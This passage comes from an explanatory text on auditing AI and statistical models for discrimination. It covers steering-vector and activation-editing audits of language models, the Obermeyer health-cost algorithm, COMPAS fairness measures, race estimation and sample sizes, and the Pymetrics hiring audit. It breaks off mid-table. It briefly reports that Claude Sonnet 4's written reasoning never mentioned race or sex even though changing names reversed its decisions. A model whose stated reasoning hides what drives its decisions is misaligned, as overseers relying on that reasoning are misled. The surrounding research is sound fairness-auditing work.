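Newer methods change a model's internal activity and measure how the decision changes. Many use a steering vector, a direction in that activity that corresponds to a concept such as sex. Suppose a layer produced only two numbers, averaging (1, 4) on texts about women and (3, 4) on texts about men. The first number would carry the information about sex. If a loan application produced (2.6, 7), an auditor could change the 2.6 to 1 or 3, keep the 7, and let the model finish its calculation. Setting the first number to 2, the midpoint, would make the application neutral with respect to sex. The same arithmetic applies to real layers, which produce thousands of numbers and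 usually spread a concept over many of them.

This method lets an auditor change how a model represents an applicant's sex without choosing a name or rewriting any text. It assumes that a single direction captures the concept, which may not be true of every concept. The direction may also capture other differences between the two sets of texts, such as topic or tone.

### An audit with steering vectors

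Cyberey and colleagues turned this into an audit procedure. The auditor removes explicit signs of the protected characteristic from the test cases and uses a separate set of texts to find a steering vector. For each case, the auditor then resets the model's activity to neutral and steers it by 11 amounts, from −1 to 1. Fitting a line through the model's answers gives a sensitivity score, which is the average change in the answer per unit of steering. The score still measures outputs, but the auditor changes the model's activity instead of its input.

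The researchers tested the steering method on four invented tasks: judging defendants from a sample of their speech, scoring credit, admitting students and answering medical exam questions. They used small open models with about seven or eight billion weights, including versions specialised in law, finance and medicine. In admissions and medicine, both steering and ordinary output tests found little bias, which suggests that steering does not produce alarming results on every task.

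The credit task used 1,000 German loan applicants. The table shows how much more likely each model was to predict bad credit for women than for men, in percentage points. A negative number means the model favoured women.

| Model | Sex stated in the file | Names given only to one sex | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
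| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 |

Changing only the stated sex showed almost no bias in Llama and suggested that the finance model, Fin-Llama3, favoured men, but steering suggested otherwise. To check, Cyberey and colleagues ran a second output test with first names added to the files. When they used names that US parents give only to girls or only to boys, the results for both models moved towards the steering scores.

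So black-box access was enough to find this bias, but steering showed that the simpler output test had missed something. The match in size is less certain, because Llama's gap shrank to 1.3 points when the researchers also included names that were around 90 per cent female or male. The steering score is also on a different scale from a gap between groups, since it measures the change per unit and moving from the masculine end to the feminine end covers two units.

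The output tests did not confirm the steering results in the judicial task. Steering towards "Black" raised the conviction rate in all four models, by 2 to 20 points per unit of steering. But when the prompt stated the speaker's race, the models convicted Black speakers less often, by 6 to 15 points. When only the dialect differed, three models convicted speakers of African American English slightly less often, and one convicted them slightly more often.

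Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the models associate some sentences with a different group than the dataset's labels do. The steering vector, which they derived from texts in the two dialects, may also partly represent informal writing. When they repeated the test with a vector derived from texts that people had written about racial identity, the effects went in the same direction, but the score for the legal model, Saul-7B, fell from 19.7 to 4.6. An auditor could reasonably report that these models' verdicts respond to something related to race, but could not say how much worse a Black defendant would fare.

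Steering isolated the effect of sex better than adding names did, which helps an auditor who wants to know what caused a difference. Adding names to the credit files altered how much other facts, such as employment history, influenced the predictions. Names changed the share of the variation in predictions explained by a single fact by up to 0.07, where 1 is all of the variation, while steering changed it by at most 0.01.

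### Realistic hiring prompts and internal editing

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used models' internal activity to remove a bias they had found by testing outputs. They changed the names on real résumés from information technology workers to suggest a different race or sex, then asked models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

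In a simple version of the task, the instructions seemed to work, with four open models showing racial gaps in interview rates of about two points or less. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

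The bias persisted at a similar size when the researchers deleted phrases in Meta's description that welcomed people from all backgrounds and might have explained the bias's direction. The gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to write out their reasoning before answering, but it came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

Reading the model's reasoning did not help detect the bias. In one test, changing the applicant's name reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on 63 résumés, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

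To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks found the directions for race and sex using invented decision scenarios that Anthropic wrote for its own tests. They then set the activity along those directions to the midpoint in every layer, for every word. This needs access to a model's internal activity, so they could do it only with the four open models. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below one point. Karvonen and Marks report that an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan removed only about half of the bias and worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed.

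The editing lowered some models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. Mistral Small 24B lost 0.1 points and Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7. A cruder method, which set the activity along each direction to zero, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. In settings without bias, the edited models' overall acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

Internal editing also helped explain a preference. In another test, the researchers removed the applicants' names and added a line about an alumni network. The models preferred applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. An output test cannot easily show whether this preference comes from race or from something else about the colleges, such as prestige. Neutralising the race direction, which the researchers had found without using any college names,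 greatly reduced the preference. This is fairly good evidence that the models were treating the college as a sign of race.

The prompts were still simpler than real recruitment and usually had no detailed job description. The study compared only Black with White applicants and men with women. It shows that the models' decisions depended on race and sex in these prompts, but not how many real applicants lost an interview.

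### Race and sex in medical models

A study of medical notes shows that a model can represent race in a disturbing way without that representation explaining its decisions. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to examine two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activity into thousands of "features", each of which responds to a narrow range of texts. People or other models then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

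The labels can be misleading. When the researchers ran the model on hospital notes, a feature labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements, so they relabelled the features using medical text. The feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to the words "African American", but also to cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

Ahsan and Wallace then strengthened this feature and asked the models whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. None of the models' explanations mentioned race. These effects are too large to indicate how the models behave in ordinary use, because the researchers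 chose how much to strengthen the features partly by how many "yes" answers resulted.

More realistic tasks gave a different result. The researchers wrote a Black and a White version of each patient's notes and asked, for example, whether the patient was at risk of uterine fibroids or should receive pain medication. How strongly the models leaned towards "yes" differed by race in all five tests, though in one test the smaller model leaned more towards giving Black patients pain relief. Switching off the race features changed how strongly the models leaned towards "yes" by less than 3 per cent. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five tests. The researchers suspect that in complicated notes, information about race is mixed with medical information in many other features. An inspector who had found the alarming feature might therefore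 have blamed it for a bias that came mostly from other features.

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, give another example of highly active neurons that explain little of a model's behavior. They asked three models to guess patients' race from notes that mentioned only a language or a country. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Reversing a group of neurons that the researchers had linked to explicit racial terms corrected more of these errors than reversing a group linked to Asian countries and languages, even though the second group was more active during the task. Hu and colleagues did not test whether either group affects diagnosis or treatment.

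In some cases the internal and external tests agree. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked the open model OLMo 7B to invent patients with sarcoidosis, a disease of the lungs and other organs. It made 98 per cent of them women, compared with about 64 per cent of real US patients. The researchers then made every patient male by replacing the model's activity at one point in one layer with amplified activity recorded as it processed the sentence "The patient is Male". Information about race was spread over more layers and was harder to change.

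They then used the same technique on 1,000 summaries of hospital stays by patients with anxiety, asking the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. The model's answer was yes more often when they made the patient female instead of male, by 3.5 percentage points, and Black instead of White, by about 8 points. An ordinary output test, which stated the patient's sex or race in the prompt, also found both effects, with differences of 3.6 and 4.3 points. The larger internal estimate for race is uncertain because it varied a lot between four wordings of the question.

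It is not obvious which patients such a difference would harm. If a clinic offers extra help to everyone the model flags, White men with depression could miss out on that help. If doctors are too quick to blame a flagged patient's physical symptoms on depression, Black women could be worse off. To find out, an auditor would need to know what the clinic does with the predictions and what happens to its patients.

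## Records of real decisions and what their statistics can miss

An auditor can learn how a model affects real people by studying the logs of scores and decisions that hospitals, courts and lenders keep. Unlike a paired test, these logs cover the actual mix of people the model scores, so they can reveal harm caused by proxies or a badly chosen objective.

### A health score that predicted cost

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied models of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

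The model scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of scores. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The researchers had scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. If the score measured need equally well for both groups, these patients should have been about equally ill. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

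To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They swapped a White patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The swaps relied on illnesses recorded after the model had made its predictions, so we should not expect a real model to match that figure.

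Several common output tests would have missed the problem. Black patients made up 11.9 per cent of the records but 17.7 per cent of those above the cut-off, so the model selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of White patients. Under the four-fifths rule, White patients would have appeared disadvantaged. A paired test that changed only the patient's race would have found no difference, because race was not an input.

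The harm came from what the model was trained to predict, which was how much each patient would cost the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate cost predictions understated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that Black patients cost less partly because poverty made it harder for some to get care, and that distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases also played a part.

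The researchers confirmed this by training three new models that differed only in their objective and did not receive race as an input. The table describes the patients each model placed above the 97th percentile.

| Objective | Black patients' share of those selected | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
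| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

An inspector who knew the objective might have asked whether cost was a good measure of need. But predicting cost was standard practice in the industry, and measuring the harm it did required health records. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, warn that an audit that starts after an institution has chosen the objective may certify an unequal policy. An auditor who had accepted cost as the true outcome would have passed this model.

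Doctors' review corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had picked those with the worst predicted health in each band.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the objective to a mixture of health and cost, but kept the same inputs and training process, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

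### COMPAS and measures that conflict

Obermeyer's team could choose a measure that fitted the programme's purpose of helping the sickest patients. In criminal justice, people disagree about which measure matters. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how journalists obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them to later arrests. The journalists counted any score above "low" as higher risk.

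| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, arrested again within two years | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, arrested again within two years | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |
| **Base rate** (share arrested again) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| **False positive rate** (rated higher risk, among those not arrested again) | 44.8% | 23.5% |
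| **False negative rate** (rated low risk, among those arrested again) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| **Predictive value** (arrested again, among those rated higher risk) | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded that the COMPAS risk score was biased, because Black defendants who were not arrested again were almost twice as likely as White ones to have received a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating meant much the same for both groups, since similar shares of those who received it were arrested again, a condition researchers call predictive parity.

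Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were asking for things that generally cannot go together. Let *p* be a group's base rate, PPV its predictive value, FNR its false negative rate and FPR its false positive rate. Then

FPR = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The formula follows from counting. Out of every 100 people, 100 × *p* will be arrested again, and the score correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of them. For each person it correctly flags, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV others. The false positive rate is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the 100 × (1 − *p*) who will not be arrested again.

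Suppose COMPAS had a predictive value of 61 per cent and a false negative rate of 37 per cent for both groups. With base rates of 51.4 per cent for Black defendants and 39.4 per cent for White defendants, the formula gives false positive rates of about 43 and 26 per cent respectively. Better engineering could reduce both false positive rates, but they would stay unequal unless the base rates became equal or the score stopped wrongly flagging anyone.

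The imaginary bank from the first section has the same problem. Among the borrowers its model approved, 680 of 720 in Group A and 255 of 270 in Group B repaid, which is 94.4 per cent in each case. The bank could cite those figures as proof of equal treatment. A critic with the same log could point out that the model refused 15 per cent of creditworthy borrowers in Group A and 32 per cent in Group B.

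Other measures conflict too. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* includes a model trained to predict high incomes while giving men and women similar selection rates. On one dataset, the selection rates differed by only 0.4 percentage points, but the share of high earners the model correctly identified differed by 32 points between men and women.

The formula does not determine which measure is right. Chouldechova considers what a high score leads to, which also mattered for the depression predictions in the previous section. A false positive harms a defendant if it leads to a harsher penalty, but may help if it leads to extra support.

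### Outcomes that are wrong in the records

The ProPublica data also show that a log can contain errors. The journalists matched people's records by name and date of birth, and they found errors in 3.75 per cent of the 400 cases they checked.

ProPublica's data contained a larger mistake that went unnoticed for three years. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) explains that the journalists needed two years of follow-up, so they dropped people scored after 1 April 2014, but they kept only those from that later period who had already reoffended. This added 998 reoffenders to the data. Removing them lowers the overall two-year base rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent and also lowers the predictive values. The false positive rates do not change, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, so the disparity that ProPublica emphasised remains.

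The records also count arrests, whereas the courts want to predict crimes. Suppose 40 of every 100 people in each of two groups commit another crime, and the police arrest 30 of the 40 in Group A but only 20 of the 40 in Group B. A perfect predictor of crime would flag all 40 in each group. An auditor who checked its predictions against arrests would count 10 of the 70 people not arrested in Group A (14 per cent) and 20 of the 80 in Group B (25 per cent) as wrongly flagged, and would mistakenly conclude that the model was biased. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would pass the same audit, although it would miss 20 of the people who reoffended in Group B and only 10 in Group A.

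*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that such errors also affect the choice of inputs. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer crimes but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but can worsen its predictions of crime. The researchers had to simulate the crimes because no complete record of them exists.

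*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses three statistical methods to look for bias in the COMPAS data itself. It estimates a bias against Black people of 12 to 19 per cent, depending on the method, after controlling for the other recorded variables. It calls these estimates causal, but they could still reflect differences that the dataset doesn't record.

### Why success rates among those selected can mislead

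Northpointe's defence resembles the outcome test, which economists use on human decision-makers. Gary Becker proposed the test, which compares how well decisions turn out for each group. If Black borrowers repay their loans more often than White borrowers, the lender may have demanded more of Black applicants before approving a loan.

The outcome test can mislead because a success rate averages over everyone selected, while a double standard affects people near the cut-off. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example about police searches. Suppose every White driver has either a 1 or a 75 per cent chance of carrying contraband, and every Black driver either a 1 or a 50 per cent chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10 per cent. They find contraband in 75 per cent of searches of White drivers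 and 50 per cent of searches of Black drivers. The outcome test suggests that officers search Black drivers on weaker evidence, although they apply the same rule to everyone. Researchers call this problem infra-marginality.

Comparing search rates as well as success rates does not always show which group officers discriminate against. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations that would produce identical search logs. In both, officers search 71 per cent of red drivers and 64 per cent of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39 and 44 per cent of those searches. In one situation, officers search red drivers when the chance of contraband is at least 30 per cent and blue drivers when it is at least 35 per cent, so they discriminate against red drivers. In the other, the thresholds are 30 per cent for red drivers and 25 per cent for blue drivers, so they discriminate against blue drivers.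 The situations also differ in how much the chance of carrying contraband varies among drivers in each group, which the logs do not record.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, are more optimistic about combining the two comparisons. They prove that if a lender approves one group less often than other applicants, and the group's approved members repay more often, then the lender held that group to a stricter standard. The proof assumes that the group's share of the applicants with a given chance of repayment steadily rises or steadily falls as that chance rises. This tends to hold when the lender finds applicants from each group about equally hard to judge.

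The second police example breaks that assumption, so the disagreement is about how often such cases arise. Gaebler and Goel checked data on loans, law students, defendants and police stops, and found that the assumption approximately held in each. They had to estimate people's chances from incomplete records, so the check is also approximate. When they applied the combined test to 2.8 million police stops in California, they found widespread discrimination against Black and Hispanic people in decisions to search.

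Inspecting how a model is built removes part of this problem. If the code applies the same 10 per cent limit to everyone, an auditor can read the bank's cut-off directly instead of inferring it from repayment rates. But the model may still overestimate the risk of one group. To check, the auditor has to compare repayment among borrowers with the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of patients with the same score.

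### Outcomes that nobody observes

That comparison is possible only for people who received loans. Suppose a bank approves 540 of 1,000 applicants from one group, and 510 of them repay. The bank's records don't show how many of the 460 refused applicants would have repaid. The share of creditworthy applicants it wrongly refused could therefore be anywhere from zero, if none of the 460 would have repaid, to 47 per cent (460 of 970), if all of them would have.

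A bank could narrow the range by approving a few applicants at random, though this would lead to some defaults. Some researchers instead compare the outcomes of cases assigned more or less at random to stricter or more lenient officials. As Gaebler and Goel note, this works only in certain settings and requires data on each official's decisions. A bank that sends every application through one model can't use this method, because it has no such differences in strictness to study.

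The health study largely avoided this problem because the hospital recorded the health of all its patients, whether or not they received extra help. The programme could still have distorted the comparison by improving the health of those it enrolled, but the researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

### When the log does not include race

The hospital had patients' own descriptions of their race, and ProPublica used the sheriff's classifications. Many lenders and employers have neither, so an auditor may estimate race from other information. A common US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames with figures on the person's neighbourhood.

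Errors in these guesses can hide a disparity. The bank approves 72 per cent of Group A and 54 per cent of Group B. Suppose the groups are the same size, and the auditor guesses correctly for 80 per cent of each, with errors unrelated to who gets approved. The people labelled A then include some from Group B, so their approval rate is 0.8 × 72 + 0.2 × 54, or 68.4 per cent. The rate for those labelled B is 57.6 per cent. The impact ratio rises from its true value of 0.75 to 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule.

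Equally accurate guesses about people's group can also exaggerate a disparity. Suppose 80 per cent of Group A and 20 per cent of Group B live in the north of a city, and a bank approves 80 per cent of applicants from the north and 40 per cent from the south, whatever their group. The true approval rates are 72 per cent for A and 48 per cent for B, a gap of 24 points. An auditor who labels everyone in the north A and everyone in the south B is again right 80 per cent of the time, but finds a gap of 40 points. The auditor overstates the gap because the guess and the bank's decision both depend on where people live.

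The auditor could correct for either error by learning the true race of a sample of applicants, for instance through a survey, and checking how the wrong guesses relate to the decisions. The overall accuracy of the guesses is not enough to make this correction, since it was 80 per cent in both examples.

### How many people an audit needs

Even a complete and accurate log may cover too few people. Auditors usually test at a significance level of 5 per cent, which means that if the model treats both groups alike, chance will produce a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. They also aim for 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. If the selection rates are *a* and *b*, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

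*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] ÷ (*a* − *b*)².

The figure 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. To detect a difference between selection rates of 50 and 40 per cent, the auditor needs about 385 people per group (7.85 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01). For rates of 5 and 4 per cent, the auditor needs about 6,700 per group (7.85 × 0.0859 ÷ 0.0001), although the impact ratio is 0.8 in both cases.

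Adding people from the larger group helps only up to a point. If the log contains 100 people from the group selected at 40 per cent, the audit has only about an even chance of detecting the difference, however many people from the other group it includes. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to plan for groups of unequal size. An employer's auditor can also combine data from several jobs to get a larger sample, though the total may hide differences between the jobs.

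Error rates require still more data, because each is calculated only from people with a particular outcome. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical models, therefore uses the number of patients with the outcome in the smallest subgroup to calculate the smallest detectable difference. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), one comparison of racial groups in diabetes data rests on 43 hospital readmissions from 38 patients in one group and 31 from 24 patients in the other.

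The same study reran its models under different numerical settings to see whether its fairness verdicts changed. In 17 cases, sampling error alone made it unclear whether the disparity was above or below the 0.05 limit, and changing the settings altered 6 of those verdicts. It altered none of the 43 verdicts where the disparity was clearly above or below the limit. An auditor who reports only "pass" or "fail" would hide which verdicts might change with the settings.

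The four-fifths rule is especially unreliable with small numbers. Suppose 200 people apply for 20 jobs, and 24 of them belong to a minority. If the employer hires two minority applicants and 18 others, the impact ratio is 0.81 and the employer passes. If it hires one minority applicant and 19 others, the ratio is 0.39 and it fails. A course outline from Portland State University summarises simulations with 200 applicants, 12 per cent of them from minorities, in which the rule produced false alarms 10 to 35 per cent of the time.

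Under the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), a ratio below four-fifths may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. A ratio above four-fifths may still count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. Raghavan and Kim note that courts have generally refused to treat the ratio as decisive. They consider it a crude measure that flags some harmless practices and misses some that deserve scrutiny.

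### Searching for disadvantaged subgroups

An and colleagues' résumé study showed that comparing applicants only by race can hide a disadvantage for Black men. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) examine the same problem for subgroups defined by many characteristics. Suppose a bank approves every man in Group A and every woman in Group B, and refuses everyone else. If the four combinations of sex and group are equally common, each sex and each group has an approval rate of 50 per cent.

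Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical as characteristics are added. Ten yes-or-no characteristics allow 59,049 possible subgroup definitions, because a definition can require, exclude or ignore each one. Twenty allow about 3.5 billion. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in general. They propose training a second model to search for it, which can work well in practice. But failing to find a badly treated subgroup does not prove that none exists, as with the classifier that failed to guess applicants' groups from rent and pay.

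A wide search also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 1,000 subgroups at the 5 per cent level and the model treats them all alike, about 50 will appear to suffer discrimination. The simplest correction is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. In the example of 50 and 40 per cent selection, that raises the sample needed from 385 to nearly 1,200 people per group. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) offers a method for flagging which subgroups on a list exceed a permitted disparity, but the auditor has to supply the list.

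Some subgroups are too small for any result to be conclusive. If a model refuses 80 per cent of all applicants and refuses all 13 members of a subgroup, chance would produce that result 5.5 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent limit for statistical significance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates where this boundary lies for subgroups of different sizes.

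*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends that auditors call such subgroups "unresolved" instead of reporting that they found no disparity. Auditors could collect more data or merge similar subgroups. If they suspect harm in a subgroup that is still too small, the paper advises them to examine the inputs, the structure of the decision procedure and documented practice, since there may be little other evidence for the smallest groups.

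### Testing repeatedly as data arrive

Each time an auditor checks a growing log, there is another chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests at the 5 per cent level after each of five equal batches of data, and stops at the first significant result, will wrongly flag a fair model as discriminatory about 14 per cent of the time. With ten batches, the figure is about 19 per cent.

Sequential tests let an auditor check the evidence repeatedly as it accumulates. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* describes one that updates after every query. It finds the pair of selection rates that best fits the data among pairs whose gap exceeds the permitted limit, and the best-fitting pair among those whose gap is within the limit. If the data are at least 16 times as likely under the first pair as under the second, the auditor reports a violation. If they are at least 4.75 times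 as likely under the second as under the first, the auditor reports compliance. Otherwise the auditor keeps querying until it reaches 4,000 queries or runs out of test records.

The researchers tried this on models that predict who has a high income, allowing a gap of up to five percentage points between men and women. The table shows results from 20 runs per model for an auditor who sees only yes-or-no decisions.

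| What the auditor compares | True gap (points) | Average queries | Correct | Wrong | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | 17.2 | 191 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Selection rates | 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Share of high earners recognised | 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Share of high earners recognised | 0.9 | 1,257 | 90% | 10% | 0% |

The method saves many queries when the gap is far from the limit, but often reaches no verdict when the gap is close to it. A test on a fixed sample got the third case right every time, but this was almost certain to happen because it used all 3,362 available records, the same ones the researchers had used to calculate the true gap.

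Using the raw numbers behind each decision reduced the average number of queries in the second case from 2,349 to 708. But like the paper's method for scores, this version does not directly test the gap in selection rates. The researchers took the stopping points from a simpler statistical problem and do not guarantee exact error rates.

The test also assumes that the provider answers honestly and that the model stays the same throughout. If a bank retrains its model halfway through a year of monthly checks, the auditor will combine evidence about two models. The decisions alone may not show the change, so the auditor needs a record of which version made each decision.

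## A hiring vendor whose code was audited first and whose outcomes were measured later

Pymetrics sold hiring tests to large employers and promised to check every model for bias before using it. In 2020 it paid university researchers to inspect the code that did the checking, and they concluded that the code worked as promised. It later gave another group of researchers its recommendations on about 4.2 million job applications. They found dozens of positions for which Pymetrics had recommended Black or Asian applicants at much lower rates than other applicants.

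### From games to a recommendation

Applicants to a Pymetrics client play short online games based on psychological experiments. One involves popping balloons and measures willingness to take risks. Software turns each person's play into numbers, and the code the researchers audited used 64 of these as inputs.

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company built a model for each client. Between 50 and 100 of the client's best employees in a role played the games. Developers then trained a classifier to tell these employees apart from a sample of past players chosen to resemble likely applicants. They used a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two sets of examples. The model therefore scored applicants by how closely their play resembled that of the client's best employees.

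If most of those employees were White, the model might reward habits of play that are more common among White people. To guard against this, developers kept a separate reference group of more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex, with equal numbers from each group. They searched combinations of the 64 inputs for a model that was accurate and passed the four-fifths rule on the reference group. They tested the final model at two cut-offs, the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores, which usually separated applicants into "not recommended", "recommended" and "highly recommended". If no model passed, the company worked with the client to choose different employees as examples, or abandoned the model.

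So the company's safeguard was itself an output test. The auditors who read its code were checking whether it ran that test properly.

### The 2020 code audit

Northeastern University signed a contract with Pymetrics in March 2020, and Wilson and three colleagues there did the audit that summer. The company paid for it through a grant to the university before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors kept the right to publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem, and they did not tell it in advance which tests they would run. They also published the contract and the budget.

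The arrangement still left the company some influence. Four of its employees are co-authors of the published paper, although the paper states that they did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results. At the company's request, the auditors' fuller report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, leaves out the section on model training. The auditors also agreed beforehand not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule and not to examine combinations of race and sex.

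Pymetrics gave the auditors its source code, internal manuals and eight "notebooks", files in which developers run code and record the results. One notebook was a blank template and seven came from completed projects, but only one came with its data. The auditors assumed that this material was representative. To check, they watched an employee build and release a model.

They asked five questions:

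| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as the manuals describe? | Yes, for five racial groups and two sexes |
| Do the models use race or sex as inputs? | No, and the training data contain no obvious proxies such as zip codes |
| Could a client get a biased model through the check by supplying manipulated data? | The auditors tried and failed |
| Could an employee release a model without checking it? | The software allowed it, but two employees had to review each model |
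| Does the way the company prepares its data distort the check? | Not enough to change the result |

For the third question, the auditors invented employee data with too many White men, among other tricks. Sometimes the search still found a model that passed, and sometimes it found none and stopped. For the fourth, they relied on the company's procedures. A developer had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, and a second developer reviewed it.

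The fifth question shows why it helps to run a model as well as read its code, because an inspector who had only read the code might have reported a serious flaw in how the company handled missing data. When players skipped part of a game, the company filled the gap with the median value for all players. Black players tended to have more gaps, so the company was guessing more of their data. The auditors took 8,120 players with complete records, deleted some of their values and compared seven ways of restoring them. The company's method did worst, but when the auditors repeated the bias check using data from the other six methods, the model still passed at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile.

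The auditors concluded that Pymetrics had passed. The fuller report states that the company's process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule". This finding describes how the models treated the reference group before release, because the auditors did not test models in use.

Wilson and colleagues also could not directly check whether the reference group resembled the people who would apply for a particular job. The group contained only past applicants who had volunteered their race and sex. Pymetrics supplied an internal study of about 40,000 people at four clients, which found that different groups were about equally willing to disclose this information. The company also showed that its players came from 191 countries and that its models covered a wide range of occupations. Wilson and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring, but noted that it did not guarantee enough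 diversity for every job. Pymetrics said that it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. The auditors considered this a reasonable safeguard, but did not audit it.

### Four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed what happened to real applicants. Its data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data and could ask for confidential information to be removed from the paper, but it could not veto the findings.

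The data record whether the model recommended each applicant, not whether the employer hired them. The researchers treated "not recommended" as a rejection, because a position received 2,404 applications on average and employers were unlikely to review them all by hand. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference from the most recommended group was statistically significant.

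When the researchers pooled all the applications, every racial group passed. The models recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants, the highest rate of any group. The results differed when the researchers examined each position separately.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
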